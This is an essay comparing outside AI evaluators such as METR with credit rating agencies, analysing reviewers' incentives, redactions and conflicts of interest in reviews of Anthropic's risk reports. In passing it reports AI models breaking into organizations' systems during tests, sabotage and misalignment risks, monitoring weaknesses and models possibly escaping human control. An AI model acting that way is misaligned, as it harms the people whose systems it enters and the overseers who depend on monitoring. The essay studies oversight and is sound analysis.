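Dimitrov and colleagues explain the result with Morris's theory, in which an honest adviser slants its advice to avoid resembling a biased one. After the crisis, people suspected agencies of favoring issuers, and a harsh rating was the best protection. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch was weak and the two older agencies had more reputation to protect, which supports this explanation. The law applied to every agency at once, so there were no unaffected agencies to compare, but they found that neither the business cycle nor the characteristics of the firms accounted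 for the change.

Another part of the act made agencies liable for ratings that issuers quoted in their bond prospectuses. It failed within days because the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required a rating in the prospectuses of some asset-backed bonds, and sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC stopped enforcing the requirement. An AI reviewer facing heavy liability could also decline the work.

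A short calculation shows why one-sided penalties have this effect. Suppose a reviewer loses k₁ for each point by which its figure turns out too low, and k₂ for each point by which it turns out too high. Its best report is the figure m for which:

Probability(θ ≤ m) = k₁/(k₁ + k₂)

If the penalties for overstating and understating risk are equal, the reviewer reports its median estimate. If the penalty for understating is nine times as large, the reviewer reports a figure that it thinks has a 90% chance of being at or above the true risk. The table gives the resulting overstatement for a reviewer whose beliefs follow a normal distribution.

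| Cost of understating compared with overstating | Overstatement for a well-understood model (standard deviation of 2) | Overstatement for a poorly understood model (standard deviation of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 9 times | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| 99 times | 4.7 | 23.3 |

An overseer could subtract the overstatement if it knew how uncertain the reviewer was. Otherwise, a report of 63 might mean a poorly understood model at about 50 or a well-understood one at about 60. If the reviewer loses nothing by overstating, its safest choice is to give every model the maximum, which it can do without running a test.

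The public may want some extra caution about catastrophes. In that case, the overseer can get it more efficiently by lowering its own limit for acceptable risk and asking reviewers for their best estimate. Penalizing false alarms as well would keep reviewers honest, but a false alarm about an AI catastrophe is even harder to prove than a false reassurance.

### One reviewer and one developer

AI models don't receive letter grades, and the nonprofit METR, their best-known outside reviewer, doesn't work like a rating agency. In its fullest study of Anthropic, METR took no payment from the company beyond free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR needs access from the company, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 show how the terms of that access,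 and METR's conclusions, have changed.

The earliest was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried a very low risk of sabotage, defined as acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, examined sample data and interviewed key employees. Anthropic also completed a checklist of the assumptions its case depended on, though METR couldn't publish the answers.

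METR agreed with the conclusion. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might engage in simple "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would miss, but it thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the cuts in the public version. These were small and covered topics such as training methods and data filtering, and METR considered them justified on balance.

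An earlier draft of that review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which is what a review should achieve, but a reader who sees only the final version cannot rule out that the reviewer softened its findings. In 2026 METR began to publish its verdicts on both the original report and the revised one, as it did in March for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). This leaves a record like the one Griffin and Tang found in the rating agency's model.

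METR was much more critical in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR judged that the section didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate the work completely.

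METR still thought the conclusion was correct, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested the model wasn't capable enough. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An overseer who discounts the developer's figure could not have reached that judgment. The figure needed no adjustment, but the method that produced it might not have revealed a dangerous model.

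### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during internal tests. According to the August report, the evidence could still support "very low", so the new rating may partly reflect a more cautious reading of evidence Anthropic already had.

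Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is the company's own model, so the review is not independent.

Voluntarily raising a risk rating is weak evidence of a developer's candor here, because the incidents were already public and an unchanged rating would have been difficult to defend. The size of the increase is also hard to judge, because these documents don't assign numbers to "low" or "very low". METR's 2025 review, in agreeing with Anthropic about the risk, called it "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed conclusions. An official who based a rule on the difference would be relying on a distinction that the reviewer had not drawn consistently.

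METR responded to the new rating in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusion.

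Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had cut from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So an outsider who trusted the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, even though the headline rating was about right.

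A veto over publication can hide an unfavorable review, though it doesn't make a favorable one any less accurate. It may also tempt a reviewer to tone down the wording to get the rest published.

### The November assessment

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced new terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish the results. The team's six members received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

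The importance of redaction became clear on November 5, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

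METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material. Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had stated that the companies held back almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

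The evidence that remained public was mostly about benchmark scores. By METR's main estimate, these had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a warning sign that AI may be starting to improve itself, and someone with only the public figures can't tell whether the company has passed that point.

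In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

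The public statement probably gave Anthropic's best estimate accurately, but it left out how close that estimate was to the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as METR's study, agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it.

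| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's part in what became public | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, interviews | Made small cuts to its own report, which METR thought justified | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and some non-public material | Prepared a revised report; METR reviewed both versions | Section didn't support its conclusion, which was right on other evidence |
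| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026, automated research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence from the accompanying study | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR's access grew over this period, and so did the share of its evidence that nobody else could check. Even in November, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

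### Is METR independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and whatever authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with people from AI labs. Under the rules for financial auditors, having lived with or dated the people they audit would generally count as a conflict of interest. Gyges wrote in September, before the new terms, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

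*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about an AI catastrophe. A critic who thinks the movement exaggerates the danger will expect its members to overstate risk, while one who worries about friendships with Anthropic's staff will expect METR to understate it. An overseer who takes both suspicions seriously again can't tell the direction of a bias, this time the reviewer's, and should give the reviewer's figure less weight instead of moving it up or down.

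METR's main defense is to disclose its conflicts of interest. It revealed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. That access plays the role that the fee has in the model of rating agencies. A reviewer who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer pays nothing.

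METR's record is some evidence that it hasn't been gentle. It found against Anthropic's reasoning in May. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and reported vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents.

The November finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks because, although it went beyond what Anthropic had told the public, it also helped the company's case for regulation. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions and linked them to Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down and to a proposed legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A reviewer shows little independence by disagreeing with a client in a way the client may welcome. The May review is more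 persuasive because it publicly showed that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, and it's hard to see what the company gained from that.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even if every reviewer were trustworthy, others could neither test nor learn from their judgments without seeing the evidence. Financial auditors check standardized claims by agreed methods, but AI companies rarely make such claims, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Reviewers therefore offer mostly personal judgment. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face also wants tests that others can repeat.

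Anthropic answers that some evidence could help criminals or competitors, so without a trusted reviewer there would be no outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all.

### Who should choose and pay

Developers currently choose their own reviewers. Anthropic tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest by seeking evaluators who have expertise, own none of its shares and do not depend on it. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture and has talked to several other organizations. Using more reviewers can increase scrutiny, but it can also give the company more opinions to choose from. Requiring the company to announce each review before it starts, and letting every reviewer publish, would prevent the kind of ratings shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp describe.

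A body inside the company but outside management could make the choice. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't used it.

The state could also assign reviewers and pay them from a common fund, as the trial in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex bonds, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study of the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Assigned reviewers would need back-checks, as in Gujarat, and for AI they would also need a legal right of entry, since an assigned reviewer the company can turn away is worse off than an invited one.

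Perhaps only some reviewers need to answer to someone other than the developer. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate the same company. The British government's AI Security Institute could do something similar by publishing its own results on models that METR has reviewed.

Legislators can also demand the evidence directly. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz backed the idea.

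### Where the discount goes

A review changes the adjustment an overseer should make, and the size of the change depends on how the reviewer reached its estimate. Suppose a developer's evidence makes a model look 4 points safer than it is, and a reviewer publishes its own estimate.

| How the reviewer works | Points the overseer should add |
|---|---|
| No review | 4 |
| Accepts the developer's evidence | 4 |
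| Bases half of its estimate on that evidence and half on its own accurate tests | 2 |
| Does the same, but shades its figure by 1 point to keep its access | 3 |
| Has already corrected for the developer's slant | 0 |

Adding 4 points is right in the first two cases. In the last it produces an error of 4 points, because the overseer corrects for a slant that the reviewer has already removed. Reviewers could prevent this by stating what they adjusted and how much of their conclusion rests on evidence the developer selected. METR's May review came close to doing this by separating what Anthropic's evidence supported from what METR believed on other grounds.

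Independent tests also change how the developer reports. If it just wants the lowest possible figure, halving the weight of its evidence halves its shading, from 4 points to 2, and the overseer would need to add only 1 point.

A regulator can discount a developer's claim much less once a reviewer has tested it, but when the reviewer offers a judgment based on evidence that nobody else may see, the regulator has to decide how much to discount the reviewer instead. Byrne's committee no longer has to guess how far Anthropic slants its account of the acceleration, but without the redacted evidence it has to decide how far to trust METR.
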